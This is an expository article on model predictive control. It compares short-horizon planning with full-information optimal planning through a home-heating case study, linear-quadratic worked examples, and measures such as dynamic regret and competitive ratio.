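# Model predictive control with short-horizon forecasts, compared with full-information planning

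## Planning over a moving window: the basic method

Model predictive control (MPC) runs a system, such as a heating plant or a robot, by repeatedly planning a short time ahead. At regular intervals, a computer uses a mathematical model of the system to find the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of coming steps, carries out only the first action, measures the result, and plans again. The period each plan covers moves forward with the clock, so engineers also call the method receding horizon control. Because its plans are short and its forecasts imperfect, MPC generally performs worse than a planner with exact knowledge of the system and the whole future. How much worse depends on the system, the length of the plans and the errors in them, and can be calculated exactly for some simple systems.

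The method was developed in oil refineries, although the idea is older. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, find a moving-horizon controller in a 1963 paper by Propoi, and the full procedure of measuring, planning, using the first part of the plan and starting again in a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus. The optimal-control theory of the early 1960s spread quickly in aerospace but very little in refineries and chemical plants. Such plants usually earn most when they run right at their operating limits, which the theory generally left out, and their engineers either had never met the theory or thought it impractical. Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, proposed an alternative as a doctoral project in 1969. The trade magazine Control attributes the slow start that followed to weak computers. In Cutler's own account, which Skogestad and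 Adams (2025) print in *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*, opportunity mattered at least as much. In 1973 a strike kept him inside Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months, and he wrote the program there and tried it on the plant. As manager of the catalytic cracking department, he didn't need anyone's permission. Shell adopted the result, dynamic matrix control, and Skogestad and Adams argue that Cutler alone deserves the credit for it. Richalet and colleagues, working separately, published the first description of industrial applications in 1976 and reported a gain of $150,000 a year from a single refinery column. The method has since spread to power systems, robotics and aerospace, and *Teaching model predictive control* calls this history one of the great successes of the field.

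### A house and a weather forecast

Heating a house illustrates every part of the method. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) used an MPC program to run the heat pump of an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana, for a month.

The state is whatever one must know about the present in order to predict what comes next. In this house it is a single number, the indoor temperature. The action is the electric power that goes into heating. Disturbances are outside inputs that move the state and that the controller does not choose, here mainly the outdoor temperature and the sunshine. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state, the action and the disturbance into the next state. Mulayim and colleagues used a plain heat balance, in which the indoor air loses heat through the walls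 in proportion to the difference between inside and outside, exchanges heat with the mass of the building in the same way, and gains heat from the heating system, the sun and the people at home. Over a step of one hour this becomes

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + (the effect of the weather and the building's mass),

where x is the indoor temperature and u the heating power. The number A is the weight of the present temperature in the next one, and B is the warming that an extra kilowatt brings.

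The cost function adds up everything the controller should take into account. In Indiana, it included 15 cents for each kilowatt-hour, 80 cents for each kilowatt of the highest power in the plan, and a price on every degree and hour away from the target temperature. The target was 18 °C from midnight to six in the morning and 20 °C for the rest of the day. A plan that extends past six in the morning can weigh these terms against each other, for instance by starting to heat early to avoid a peak in power.

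After correction for the weather, the heat pump used 18.1% less energy with the controller than with a constant thermostat setting (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%). A constant setting is easy to beat, and the comparison does not show how much more a planner with a perfect model and a perfect forecast would have saved.

### The loop

One turn of the loop in the Indiana house ran as follows.

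1. Observe the state: read the indoor temperature.
2. Forecast the disturbances: fetch the outdoor temperature and sunshine expected over the next 24 hours, and estimate from them how much heat the house will gain on its own.
3. Optimise over N steps: find the 24 hourly power levels with the lowest predicted total cost, within the limits of the equipment.
4. Apply the first action. The thermostat accepted only half-degree settings, so the program sent a rounded temperature setting that stood in for the planned power.
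5. An hour later, drop the other 23 planned actions and go back to the first step.

The horizon N is the number of steps over which each plan is optimal. The time a plan covers also depends on the length of a step. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, heated an occupied Swiss home with N = 32 and 15-minute steps, so each plan covered eight hours. The look-ahead k is the number of disturbances the controller has forecasts for when it chooses an action, including the disturbance about to act. N and k are often equal, but a plan can extend past the end of the forecast if it assumes something, such as average weather, for the remaining steps.

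Shi and Jones also use separate notation for measured and predicted states. x(t) is the temperature that the sensors report at time t, and a double index marks the temperature that the plan made at time t predicts for i steps later. The distinction is easy to lose because the optimiser treats the predictions as exact in step 3. Planning as if the best estimate were exactly true is called certainty equivalence. Basic MPC plans this way throughout and relies on the next measurement to correct errors.

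Limits need care for the same reason. A heat pump cannot exceed its maximum power, so the plan must always respect that bound. A comfort band for the temperature should not be absolute, because on a very cold night there may be no permitted action that keeps the house inside it, and the optimisation would then have no solution. Shi and Jones let the plan leave the band but add a penalty that rises with the square of the excess. Real temperatures still leave the band sometimes, and Shi and Jones name errors in the weather forecast and a mismatch between the model and the building among the causes.

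### Why plan again

The controller replans during the day instead of solving the problem once and carrying out all 24 actions. *Machine Learning for Smart and Energy-Efficient Buildings* (2022) gives the usual reason: the model is never fully accurate, and prediction errors compound quickly. Each hour's predicted temperature is calculated from the previous hour's prediction, so an early error affects every later hour. Starting each new plan from the measured temperature of the house keeps earlier prediction errors out of it. This also makes the action depend on the state, which turns a series of fixed plans into feedback.

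Another reason to replan in MPC is that the end of the window moves, which matters even if every forecast is correct. Each hour, a new hour enters at the far end of the window, perhaps with a cold front in it, and the best action now may change although nothing unexpected has happened. If the end stayed fixed and everything went as predicted, replanning would only reproduce the rest of the old plan, because the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal for the time that remains, as Grüne recalls in *Dynamic Programming, Optimal Control and Model Predictive Control*.

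Some controllers apply several planned steps before solving again, which saves computation. *Physics-informed linear regression is competitive with two Machine Learning methods* (2021), which compares models for residential heating and cooling, gives a rule of thumb that control generally improves when the controller solves more often and plans over a longer horizon.

### The linear-quadratic problem

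For a house with a maximum heating power, a tariff and a rounding thermostat, nobody can write the best policy down as a formula. Much of the exact theory therefore concerns a simpler case, the linear-quadratic problem. Its dynamics are

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t),

where x is now the departure of the state from its target, u the action and w the disturbance. A and B are matrices, or ordinary numbers if there is one state and one action. Each step adds to the total a cost of

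x'Qx + u'Ru,

in which the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. With a single state and action this is just Qx² + Ru². Q sets the price of being off target and R the price of acting. Twice the deviation costs four times as much, too warm is as bad as too cold, and neither x nor u has any limit. No real heating system fits that description, but the problem has a complete solution, and one can compare any controller with it to the last decimal.

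The way to the solution is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. Leave the disturbance out for a moment and take the case of one state and one action. Suppose that, from the next step onwards, the least possible cost is some number p times the square of the state. The best action now is then the u that minimises

Qx² + Ru² + p(Ax + Bu)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −ABp x / (R + B²p). Putting this back into the sum gives a cost that is again a multiple of x², with the new multiplier

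Q + A²p − A²B²p² / (R + B²p).

So a quadratic cost stays quadratic however far back one goes, and a single number carries everything about the future that the present decision needs. After enough repetitions the multiplier settles at a value P that a further repetition leaves unchanged. Written with matrices, that condition is the Riccati equation:

P = Q + A'PA − A'PB (R + B'PB)⁻¹ B'PA.

P gives the feedback gain K = (R + B'PB)⁻¹ B'PA, and the optimal action in an infinite-horizon problem is u = −Kx. The state then follows x(t+1) = F x(t) + w(t), where the closed-loop factor F = A − BK determines how much of a deviation remains one step later under optimal feedback.

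*The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) gives two conditions for this to work. Some linear feedback must be able to stabilize the system, and any part of the state that can grow without limit must affect the cost. Deviations then shrink toward zero under the optimal feedback, which for a single state means that F lies between −1 and 1. The same rule u = −Kx is still optimal when the disturbances are random, independent of each other and zero on average, and the controller has no forecast of them. The average cost per step is then P times the variance of the disturbance.

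### An example to check by hand

Let A = B = Q = R = 1, numbers that Yu and colleagues also use in one of their examples. The system is

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with a cost of x² + u² at each step.

A deviation neither fades nor grows by itself. It stays until an action removes it, and removing it has a price. The Riccati equation becomes

P = 1 + P − P² / (1 + P).

Subtracting P from both sides leaves P² / (1 + P) = 1, or P² − P − 1 = 0. The two roots are (1 + √5)/2 = 1.618 and (1 − √5)/2 = −0.618. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so P = 1.618, the golden ratio. Then K = P / (1 + P) = 1.618 / 2.618 = 0.618, and F = 1 − 0.618 = 0.382. The best feedback removes about 62% of the deviation at each step and leaves 38% for the next.

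If the state starts at x = 10 and there are no disturbances, the actions are −6.18, −2.36, −0.90 and so on, and the state falls to 3.82, 1.46 and 0.56. The cost is 100 + 38.2 = 138.2 for the first step, 20.2 for the second and 2.9 for the third. The total over all steps is 161.8, which is P times 10².

If an unforecast disturbance of +5 arrives during the first step, the state after that step is 8.82 instead of the planned 3.82. A controller that sticks to its original plan still applies −2.36, −0.90 and the remaining planned actions. These remove only the 3.82 deviation that was planned for, so the state settles at 5, where each step adds 25 to the cost for as long as the system runs. The cost of the next five steps alone is about 210. A controller that plans again acts on the observed state of 8.82, and its total cost from then on is 1.618 × 8.82², or about 126.

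### The end of the window and the terminal cost

The feedback u = −0.618x comes from an infinite-horizon problem, whereas an MPC plan covers a finite window. With no penalty after the last step, the backward recursion starts with the multiplier p at 0, and each further step in the window replaces p with 1 + p / (1 + p).

| Horizon N | Least cost over the window, from state x | First action |
|---|---|---|
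| 1 | 1.000 x² | 0 |
| 2 | 1.500 x² | −0.500 x |
| 3 | 1.600 x² | −0.600 x |
| 4 | 1.615 x² | −0.615 x |
| 5 | 1.618 x² | −0.618 x |
| no end | 1.618 x² | −0.618 x |

With N = 1 the best plan is to do nothing, since the action is penalized immediately and its benefit falls outside the window. With N = 2 and a state of 10, the plan is −5 now and 0 afterwards. The controller applies the −5 and reaches 5 as predicted, but the new plan starts with −2.5 where the old one had 0. The plan changes because the window has moved, not because the prediction was wrong. By N = 5 the first action matches that of the infinite-horizon problem to three decimals. In some other systems, a short window makes the controller drive the state away from its target.

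A terminal cost is a penalty on the last state of the window that stands in for everything that comes after. If the penalty is exactly P times the square of that state, even a one-step window gives the right answer. From x = 10, the plan minimises 100 + u² + 1.618(10 + u)², and the minimum is at u = −6.18, the same action as before. But finding the exact penalty means solving the infinite-horizon problem. This takes a line of algebra for a linear-quadratic system, but is in general very hard with limits on the actions or nonlinear dynamics, while planning over a moderate window may take a few milliseconds. According to Grüne, dynamic programming puts exact information about the future into each short problem, whereas MPC approximates that information through terminal conditions or disregards it.

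Neither the Indiana nor the Swiss house controller has a cost function that values the heat still in the building when the window closes, so a plan gains little by storing heat in its last hours. This does less harm than one might expect, because the controller never carries out that part of the plan.

### What the full-information planner knows

The full-information optimum is the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, chosen with knowledge of the true dynamics, the true costs and every disturbance until the end. A real controller can match it only by luck, but it is a useful benchmark because it does not depend on the choice of horizon or forecasting method. A controller's dynamic regret is its cost minus the optimal cost, and its competitive ratio is the worst-case ratio of its cost to the optimal cost.

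In the running example one can see exactly where the extra knowledge enters. Far from the end of the problem, the full-information planner chooses

u(t) = −0.618 [x(t) + w(t) + 0.382 w(t+1) + 0.146 w(t+2) + …],

where each weight is the one before it multiplied by F. Yu and colleagues show that MPC with exact forecasts of k disturbances, and with P as its terminal cost, follows the same formula cut off after k disturbances. It behaves, in other words, like a planner with an endless horizon who takes everything beyond the forecast to be zero.

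MPC can therefore fall short in two ways. The first loss comes from the short window. The plan omits later costs and disturbances or approximates them roughly, so this loss remains even when the model and all forecasts inside the window are exact. The second loss comes from wrong forecasts, and it would remain however long the window were. Forecasts here include predictions of the state, which can be wrong because of unexpected weather or a wrong value of A or B. Any such mismatch between what the plan assumes and what happens is called misspecification.

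In practice, the effects of window length and forecast accuracy are hard to separate, because a longer window also needs forecasts of a more distant and usually less certain future. Simulations can vary the window while keeping forecast accuracy fixed. In *Model predictive control of indoor microclimate* (2018), a simulated building in cold weather with at most 3.5 kW of heating reached an objective of 184 kWh with a two-hour window, 181 kWh with three hours and 180 kWh with four hours or more. The two-hour result was about 2% worse than the best.

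The running example separates the two losses completely. From the undisturbed start at x = 10, a controller with N = 2 and no terminal cost correctly forecasts no disturbance. It halves the state at every step, for a total cost of 166.7. The optimum is 161.8, and the difference of 4.9 is due entirely to the short window. To isolate the other loss, suppose the first step has a disturbance of +5 and the controller has the exact terminal cost. A planner who knows of the disturbance acts on 10 + 5 = 15 and chooses −9.27, for a total cost of 239.1. The controller that forecasts zero and then replans has a cost of 138.2 in the first step and 125.9 afterwards, or 264.1 in total. Replanning avoids the cost that the fixed plan would accumulate forever, but it cannot recover the 25 lost by acting on a wrong forecast in the first step.

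## Ways to measure the shortfall from full-information planning

In the running example, a two-step window cost 4.9 more than the optimum, and an unforecast disturbance cost 25 more. Whether those losses are large depends on the measure. One can subtract the optimum from the controller's cost or divide the cost by it, and one can consider a single sequence of disturbances, an average over many, or the worst. The comparator, the planner whose cost serves as the standard, also need not have full information.

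Below, w is a whole sequence of disturbances, J(w) is the controller's total cost on w, and OPT(w) is the full-information optimum on w.

### Five measures and their comparators

| Measure | What the comparator knows | What the comparator may do | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic regret | True dynamics, costs and every disturbance | Any sequence of actions | How much would perfect information save? |
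| Static regret | True dynamics, costs and every disturbance | Pick one rule from a given class and keep to it | Has a learning controller found the best fixed rule? |
| Competitive ratio | True dynamics, costs and every disturbance | Any sequence of actions | What factor can one promise whatever happens? |
| Performance ratio | Dynamics, costs, the controller's own k forecasts and the odds of what comes later | Any policy based on that knowledge | Does the controller use its forecasts well? |
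| Infinite-horizon cost ratio | Dynamics and costs; there are no disturbances | Any endless sequence of actions | Is the planning window long enough? |

Yu and colleagues summarize the dynamic regret J(w) − OPT(w) over many disturbance sequences as either its expected value over random disturbances or its largest value over a bounded set. In most of this work the controller has the true model, so regret comes only from not knowing the disturbances. *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline* (2025) gives the controller an uncertain model and compares it with a planner that knows both the true dynamics and the disturbances. If the comparator planned with the same wrong model, it would incur some of the same losses, and the regret would not include them.

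Static regret, also called policy regret, is J(w) minus the cost of the best single rule in some class. If the class is linear state feedback, the comparator is u = −Kx, with one gain K chosen with knowledge of all of w and used at every step. *Best of Both Worlds in Online Control* (Goel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) also uses a richer class, in which the control is a fixed feedback plus a fixed weighted sum of recent disturbances.

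With a competitive ratio (the largest J(w)/OPT(w)) of 1.5, a controller never costs more than 50% above the optimum.

Yu and colleagues introduced the performance ratio to separate poor use of information from lack of it. The ratio is the long-run average cost of MPC with k forecasts divided by the lowest average cost that any policy can reach with the same k. When disturbances are independent and have zero mean, the feedback u = −Kx is optimal without forecasts, so its performance ratio is 1, though its cost may still be several times the full-information optimum.

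The infinite-horizon cost ratio comes from an older branch of MPC theory that covers only the effect of the window. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) states it as a degree of suboptimality, which is 1 for a controller as good as the infinite-horizon optimum. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) bounds the controller's cost by a constant times the optimal cost. In the running example with N = 2, the ratio is 166.7/161.8 = 1.03 from every starting state. If disturbances keep arriving, both costs are infinite, so *Stability and performance of stochastic predictive control* (2013) uses the long-run average cost per step instead.

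### Where the measures disagree

Suppose the disturbances in the running example are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The full-information planner then has an average loss of 1/√5 = 0.447 per step, and MPC with exact forecasts of three disturbances has an average loss of 0.451. The ratio of the two averages is 1.008 however long the system runs, but the regret is about 3.6 after a thousand steps and 3,600 after a million. Regret can therefore grow in proportion to the running time T even when the controller is nearly optimal, and a reported regret means little without T and the size of the optimum. The long-run average can hide serious failures, because any excess loss that eventually stops has no effect on it, even if the first week was ruinous.

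The competitive ratio is undefined when the optimal cost, OPT, is 0. This happens, for example, when the state starts at 0 and no disturbance comes. If the controller wrongly forecasts a disturbance of +5, it applies −0.618 × 5 = −3.09, which moves the state to −3.09, and then has to bring it back. The total cost is 3.09² + 1.618 × 3.09² = 25, all of it in excess of the optimum. When the controller started at x = 10 and missed a real disturbance of +5, its excess cost was also 25, but OPT was 239.1, so the ratio was only 1.10.

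The two regrets are equal because, as *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes, regret in a linear-quadratic problem is a weighted square of the distance between the controller's actions and the full-information planner's. In both cases here, a single action is off by 3.09 and the weight is R + B²P = 2.618, and neither number depends on the starting state.

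There are two common ways to handle a zero optimum. *Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control* (Sabag, Lale and Hassibi, 2022) assumes that a disturbance of any frequency reaches the state, so even the full-information optimum is above zero when there is a disturbance. Goel, Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound with an extra term, J(w) < α·OPT(w) + a remainder, where α is the best possible competitive ratio. The remainder allows for sequences with a small optimum, on which a small absolute loss would otherwise produce a very large ratio.

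The ratio of expected costs can be much lower than the worst-case ratio. For example, a controller might have a cost of 10 on a calm sequence where the optimum is 1, and match the optimum of 1,000 on an equally likely stormy sequence. The worst-case ratio is 10, but the ratio of expected costs is 1,010/1,001, or about 1.01, because the stormy sequence dominates both averages. Sabag and colleagues report a far wider gap for an aircraft model, where the optimal linear feedback costs about 4 times the optimum on average in random noise and 795 times the optimum on its worst sequence.

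In the running example, the average-cost ratio under random noise equals the competitive ratio. The feedback u = −0.618x has an average cost of 1.618 per step in random noise, which is 3.618 times the optimum of 0.447, and the formula of Sabag and colleagues for systems with one state also gives a competitive ratio of 3.618. A single shock of +5 after a long quiet period gives the same ratio. The feedback controller acts only after the shock and incurs a cost of 1.618 × 25 = 40.5. The full-information planner lowers the state to −1.38 beforehand and applies −2.24 during the shock, which leaves the state at +1.38. Its total cost is 11.2, so the ratio is about 3.62.

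*Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control* minimises the largest expected regret over a set of distributions. This measure falls between average regret under one known distribution and regret on the worst disturbance sequence, and it suits cases where the disturbance statistics are known only roughly.

### The best fixed feedback gains nothing from forecasts

Much of the work on learning controllers uses static regret, where the choice of comparator matters most. *The Power of Linear Controllers in LQR Control* (Goel and Hassibi, 2020) compares ordinary feedback, which uses no information about the future, with the best gain K chosen after seeing every disturbance. If the disturbances are independent, bounded and have zero mean, the difference between their average costs approaches zero as T grows.

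The argument resembles the law of large numbers. For any fixed stabilizing gain, one disturbance changes the average cost over T steps by an amount of order 1/T, so the average cost on the actual sequence converges to its expected value. The best gain for the actual sequence is therefore close to the best gain in expectation, which can be computed in advance. In the running example, the static regret per step tends to 0, while the dynamic regret per step tends to 1.618 − 0.447 = 1.171. No controller without forecasts can guarantee a lower dynamic regret per step in the long run, because an adversary can always do at least as much harm as random noise.

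This result applies to rules that multiply the state by a fixed matrix and do not use forecasts. The full-information formula given earlier is also linear, but in the state and the coming disturbances together. MPC with three exact forecasts has a cost of 0.451 per step, compared with 1.618 for the best fixed gain, so its static regret is negative and falls further with every step. Low static regret is therefore weak evidence that MPC is planning well.

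The zero-mean assumption is also needed. Under a steady disturbance of +1, the ordinary feedback, with a gain of 0.618, settles at x = 1.618 with u = −1, giving a loss of 3.618 per step. A gain of 1 would hold the state at 1 and reduce the loss to 2 per step. Hindsight helps here because it shows that the disturbance's mean is not zero.

### Controllers built to minimise regret or the competitive ratio

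Any of these measures can also serve as a design target. Classical linear control theory offers two. H2 control minimises the expected cost under random noise, and for the problems here it gives the ordinary feedback u = −Kx. It can do badly when the disturbances are not random. H-infinity control designs against the worst disturbance by minimising the largest value of J(w)/E(w), where the energy E(w) is the sum of the squared disturbances, but it is often too cautious for random noise.

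In *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments*, Goel and Hassibi (2020) minimise the largest ratio of regret, rather than cost, to disturbance energy, (J(w) − OPT(w))/E(w). Dividing by the energy accounts for the greater regret that longer or rougher disturbance sequences allow. They then convert this problem into an H-infinity problem.

1. Fix a level γ² and require J(w) − OPT(w) < γ²E(w) for every sequence w.
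2. Move the optimum to the other side: J(w) < OPT(w) + γ²E(w). OPT(w) is quadratic in the disturbances, so the whole right-hand side is too. One can therefore write it as the energy E(z) of a new signal z.
3. Choose z so that its value at each step depends only on disturbances up to that step. The controller can then compute z as it goes.
4. Rewrite the system with z as its disturbance. The requirement is now J < E(z), an ordinary H-infinity problem, which Riccati equations solve.
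5. Lower γ until no controller meets the requirement.

This approach requires a system with twice as many state variables. The resulting action adds an H2 action in the enlarged system to a weighted sum of past disturbances, whereas the full-information planner uses a weighted sum of future disturbances.

For the competitive ratio, *Competitive Control* (Goel and Hassibi, 2021) requires J(w) < γ²OPT(w) and writes OPT(w) as the energy of a new signal. The remaining steps are the same. Sabag and colleagues later replaced the search over γ with an explicit formula for the best ratio.

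The running example is small enough to show what such a controller does. Without any forecast, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret works out as

u(t) = −0.618 x(t) − 0.276 w(t−1).

This controller adds a correction to the ordinary feedback, based on the assumption that the last disturbance will partly repeat. The correction improves performance when the disturbance is steady and worsens it when the disturbance alternates.

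| Disturbance | Full information, cost per step | Ordinary feedback | Regret-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, +1 | 1.000 | 3.618 | 2.371 |
| Independent, variance 1 | 0.447 | 1.618 | 1.818 |
| Alternating, +1 and −1 | 0.200 | 0.724 | 1.571 |

The regret-optimal rule has a regret of 1.371 per step in every row. The ordinary feedback has a regret of up to 2.618, but its ratio to the optimum is always 3.618, whereas the regret-optimal rule's ratio reaches 7.9. Sabag and colleagues prove that the ordinary feedback already has the best competitive ratio in any system with one state and one action, so no controller without forecasts can guarantee a ratio below 3.618 here.

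The two targets differ much more in larger systems. These are Sabag and colleagues' figures for the aircraft model, which has four states and three inputs. The middle columns give the maximum costs and regrets over disturbances with an energy of 1.

| Controller | Average cost in random noise | Largest cost | Largest regret | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 665 | 82,900 | 0 | 1 |
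| H2 (ordinary feedback) | 2,760 | 192,000 | 127,000 | 795 |
| H-infinity | 82,900 | 82,900 | 82,900 | 2,780,000 |
| Regret-optimal | 39,900 | 121,000 | 39,700 | 1,310,000 |
| Competitive | 4,500 | 510,000 | 437,000 | 7.74 |

The H-infinity controller's largest cost matches that of full-information planning to three digits, yet on some disturbances its cost is almost three million times the optimum. Comparing largest costs misses this because each maximum comes from that controller's own worst sequence, so the two are never compared on an easy one. The worst-case version of the performance ratio has the same defect, since it also compares separate maxima. The competitive controller has by far the largest worst-case cost in the table. It stays close to the optimum where the optimum is small and falls further behind where even full information has a high cost. The first column matters most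 for a heating bill over many ordinary winters, and the second for someone who has to survive the single worst winter.

### Tests on an aircraft and a pendulum

Goel and Hassibi tested the competitive controller on a linearised model of a Boeing 747 in level flight at 40,000 feet, with thrust and elevator angle as the actions and one step per second. The controllers have access to the current disturbance when they act, which is a look-ahead of k = 1. The best possible competitive ratio is 1.77. Ordinary feedback has a ratio of 2.8, and the H-infinity controller reaches 43.3 at some frequencies.

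In simulations with random noise, ordinary feedback had the lowest cost, as it must, and the competitive controller came close. Goel and Hassibi then tested the competitive controller under the steady disturbance that suits it best, and the controller matched the full-information cost. Under the steady disturbance that suits it worst, it had the highest cost of all the controllers, and the ratio of its cost to the full-information cost gradually rose to 1.77. A guarantee over all disturbance sequences therefore does not ensure that a controller will outperform the others on each sequence.

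The second test used MPC on a nonlinear system, an inverted pendulum. At each step the program linearised the dynamics around the current state, computed an action for the linear system and applied it to the real one. When the mean of the noise drifted up and down, ordinary feedback had about three times the control cost of the competitive controller. The competitive controller also performed clearly better in zero-mean noise, where ordinary feedback would be optimal for a linear system. Goel and Hassibi suggest that the competitive controller adapts better to the changing dynamics, but they did not test this. Their full-information benchmark for the pendulum also comes from the linearised models, so it is not the true optimum of the nonlinear problem. The pendulum results have no guarantee like the 1.77.

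None of these controllers needs a forecast, but the regret-optimal design can use one. *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments* adds the known future disturbances to the state as a list that moves up one place at each step. Only the disturbance entering at the end of the list is unknown, and the same calculation applies to this longer state. The resulting controller has the lowest worst-case regret possible for its look-ahead. MPC generally has higher worst-case regret because it assumes that disturbances beyond the look-ahead are zero. In numerical tests, *Regret of $H_\infty$ Preview Controllers* (2026) finds that the regret of regret-optimal controllers with look-ahead falls rapidly as the look-ahead grows.

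Goel and colleagues show that an algorithm can achieve both low static regret and a good competitive ratio in linear control, although no algorithm can do so in some related online problems. Their algorithm adjusts its weights on past disturbances as it runs. If the system is known, its static regret and the additive term in its competitive bound both grow no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors.

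### Systems with finitely many states

The reduction to H-infinity control requires linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and a warehouse that orders whole boxes has neither. Polatov and Sabag (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems*, solve the worst-case regret problem for any system with finite sets of states, actions and disturbances. Their controller has no forecasts, and they compare it with a policy that sees the next k disturbances. Because that policy is not the full-information optimum, low regret against it may only mean that the policy itself plans poorly.

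The comparator acts on disturbances the controller has not yet seen, so Polatov and Sabag let the comparator run k time steps behind. By then the controller has seen everything the comparator used and can work out what the comparator did. Polatov and Sabag then use a form of dynamic programming on a combined state, made up of the controller's present state, the comparator's state k time steps ago and the last k disturbances. Each iteration applies the Regret-Bellman operator, which finds the disturbance that raises regret most for each action, then chooses the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Because later regret counts for less, the iterations converge to a single solution. A separate short calculation handles the first k time steps.

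The method's drawback is the size of the combined state. In the inventory example, with 40 stock levels and 24 levels of demand, there are 38,400 combinations for k = 1 and about 22 million for k = 3. An unsold item costs 1 per period, a lost sale costs 9, and each item ordered costs 2. In one experiment, average demand switched at random between a low rate and a rate 3 higher, usually staying at each for several periods. The discounted costs were as follows:

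| Policy | Low rate 4 | Low rate 8 | Low rate 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for random demand at rate 2 | 29.8 | 65.2 | 133.7 |
| Optimal for random demand at rate 5 | 19.0 | 45.2 | 113.0 |
| Designed for the worst demand | 57.5 | 51.4 | 72.2 |
| Regret-optimal, k = 1 | 44.3 | 41.9 | 78.9 |
| Regret-optimal, k = 2 | 39.9 | 38.5 | 82.0 |

The regret-optimal policies have the lowest cost only in the middle column. When demand is close to the rate a statistical policy is designed for, they cost about twice as much as that policy, and when demand is very high, the worst-case design has a lower cost. But they never have the highest cost, and they need no estimate of the demand rate. A second example, which routes data packets over a reliable link and a congested one, gave the same pattern. The statistical design was best when its assumptions held but deteriorated sharply when they did not,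 the worst-case design was cautious throughout, and the regret-optimal policies fell between the two.

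## What is lost by planning only a few steps ahead

With an exact model and no disturbances, only the short window can make MPC worse than the optimum. In the running example, where deviations do not grow by themselves, that loss was small. In an unstable system, where they do, it can be infinite. Grüne and Rantzer (2007), in *On the infinite horizon performance of receding horizon controllers*, use an unstable system with one state and one action:

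x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with a cost of x² + u² at each step.

Without a terminal cost, the multiplier p again starts at 0, but each step of the backward recursion now replaces it with 1 + 4p / (1 + p). This gives 1, 3, 4, 4.2, 4.231 and so on, approaching P = 2 + √5 ≈ 4.236. A controller with horizon N chooses its first action using the multiplier for the N − 1 steps that follow. That action is −2px / (1 + p) and moves the state from x to 2x / (1 + p).

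| Horizon N | Predicted cost of the plan | First action | Next state | Actual cost over all steps | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 x² | 0 | 2.000 x | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | 3.000 x² | −1.000 x | 1.000 x | infinite | infinite |
| 3 | 4.000 x² | −1.500 x | 0.500 x | 4.333 x² | 2.3% |
| 4 | 4.200 x² | −1.600 x | 0.400 x | 4.238 x² | 0.05% |
| 5 | 4.231 x² | −1.615 x | 0.385 x | 4.236 x² | 0.001% |
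| no end | 4.236 x² | −1.618 x | 0.382 x | 4.236 x² | 0 |

With N = 3, for instance, each step adds 1 + 1.5² = 3.25 times the square of the current state to the objective. That square falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so the total is 3.25 / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 4.333 times x², where x is the initial state.

With N = 1, the controller never acts, and the state doubles at every step. With N = 2, it acts just enough to hold the state constant, so it incurs a cost of 2x² at every step and the total grows without bound. Yet the predicted cost of its plan is only 3x², which is below the true optimum, because the plan's second action is 0 and the doubling this would allow falls outside the window. A low predicted cost is therefore not evidence that a controller works.

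From N = 3 onwards the loss almost disappears. For any stabilizing feedback in a system with one state, the excess cost is

(gain error)² × (R + B²P) / (1 − f²) × x²,

where f is the factor by which the feedback multiplies the state. For N = 3 this is 0.118² × 5.236 / 0.75 = 0.097, the difference between 4.333 and 4.236. Each further step in the window eventually makes the gain error about 7 times smaller, and the excess cost about 47 times smaller because the error enters as a square. Li, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control for Unconstrained and Constrained Linear Quadratic*, use the matrix form of this identity and explain the square through Newton's method, which solves an equation by following tangents to its curve. In a linear-quadratic problem, MPC amounts to one Newton step towards the solution of the Riccati equation, starting from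 the multiplier that the later part of the window supplies.

### Relaxed dynamic programming

Few systems allow such a direct calculation, so Grüne and Rantzer look for an inequality that would guarantee good performance. Let ℓ(x,u) be the cost of one step, V_N(x) the least cost over a window of N steps, and V∞(x) the infinite-horizon optimum. Let u be the first action of the MPC plan and x⁺ the state it leads to. Under the optimal policy, V∞ falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step. Grüne and Rantzer ask for a weaker property from V_N under MPC. For some α between 0 and 1, and for every state x,

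V_N(x) ≥ V_N(x⁺) + α ℓ(x,u).

If this relaxed dynamic programming inequality holds with α above 0, the cost under MPC is at most 1/α times the infinite-horizon optimum.

1. Add up the inequality over the first T steps that MPC carries out. The intermediate values of V_N cancel, which leaves α × (cost of the first T steps) ≤ V_N(x(0)) − V_N(x(T)).
2. Costs are never negative, so the right-hand side is at most V_N(x(0)). That in turn is at most V∞(x(0)), because a finite window only leaves costs out.
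3. The bound is the same for every T, so it also holds for the total cost. Divide by α.

Stability also follows if every state away from the target has a positive cost. If the state did not approach the target, V_N would keep falling by amounts that do not shrink to zero and would eventually become negative, which is impossible.

In the example with N = 3, V_N falls from 4x² to 4 × (0.5x)² = x², while the cost of the step is 3.25x². So α = 3/3.25 = 0.923, and the theorem guarantees a cost within 8.3% of the optimum; the actual gap is 2.3%. With N = 2, V_N does not fall, so α is 0. With N = 1, V_N rises, and α would have to be −3. In this example, α is positive for exactly the horizons that work.

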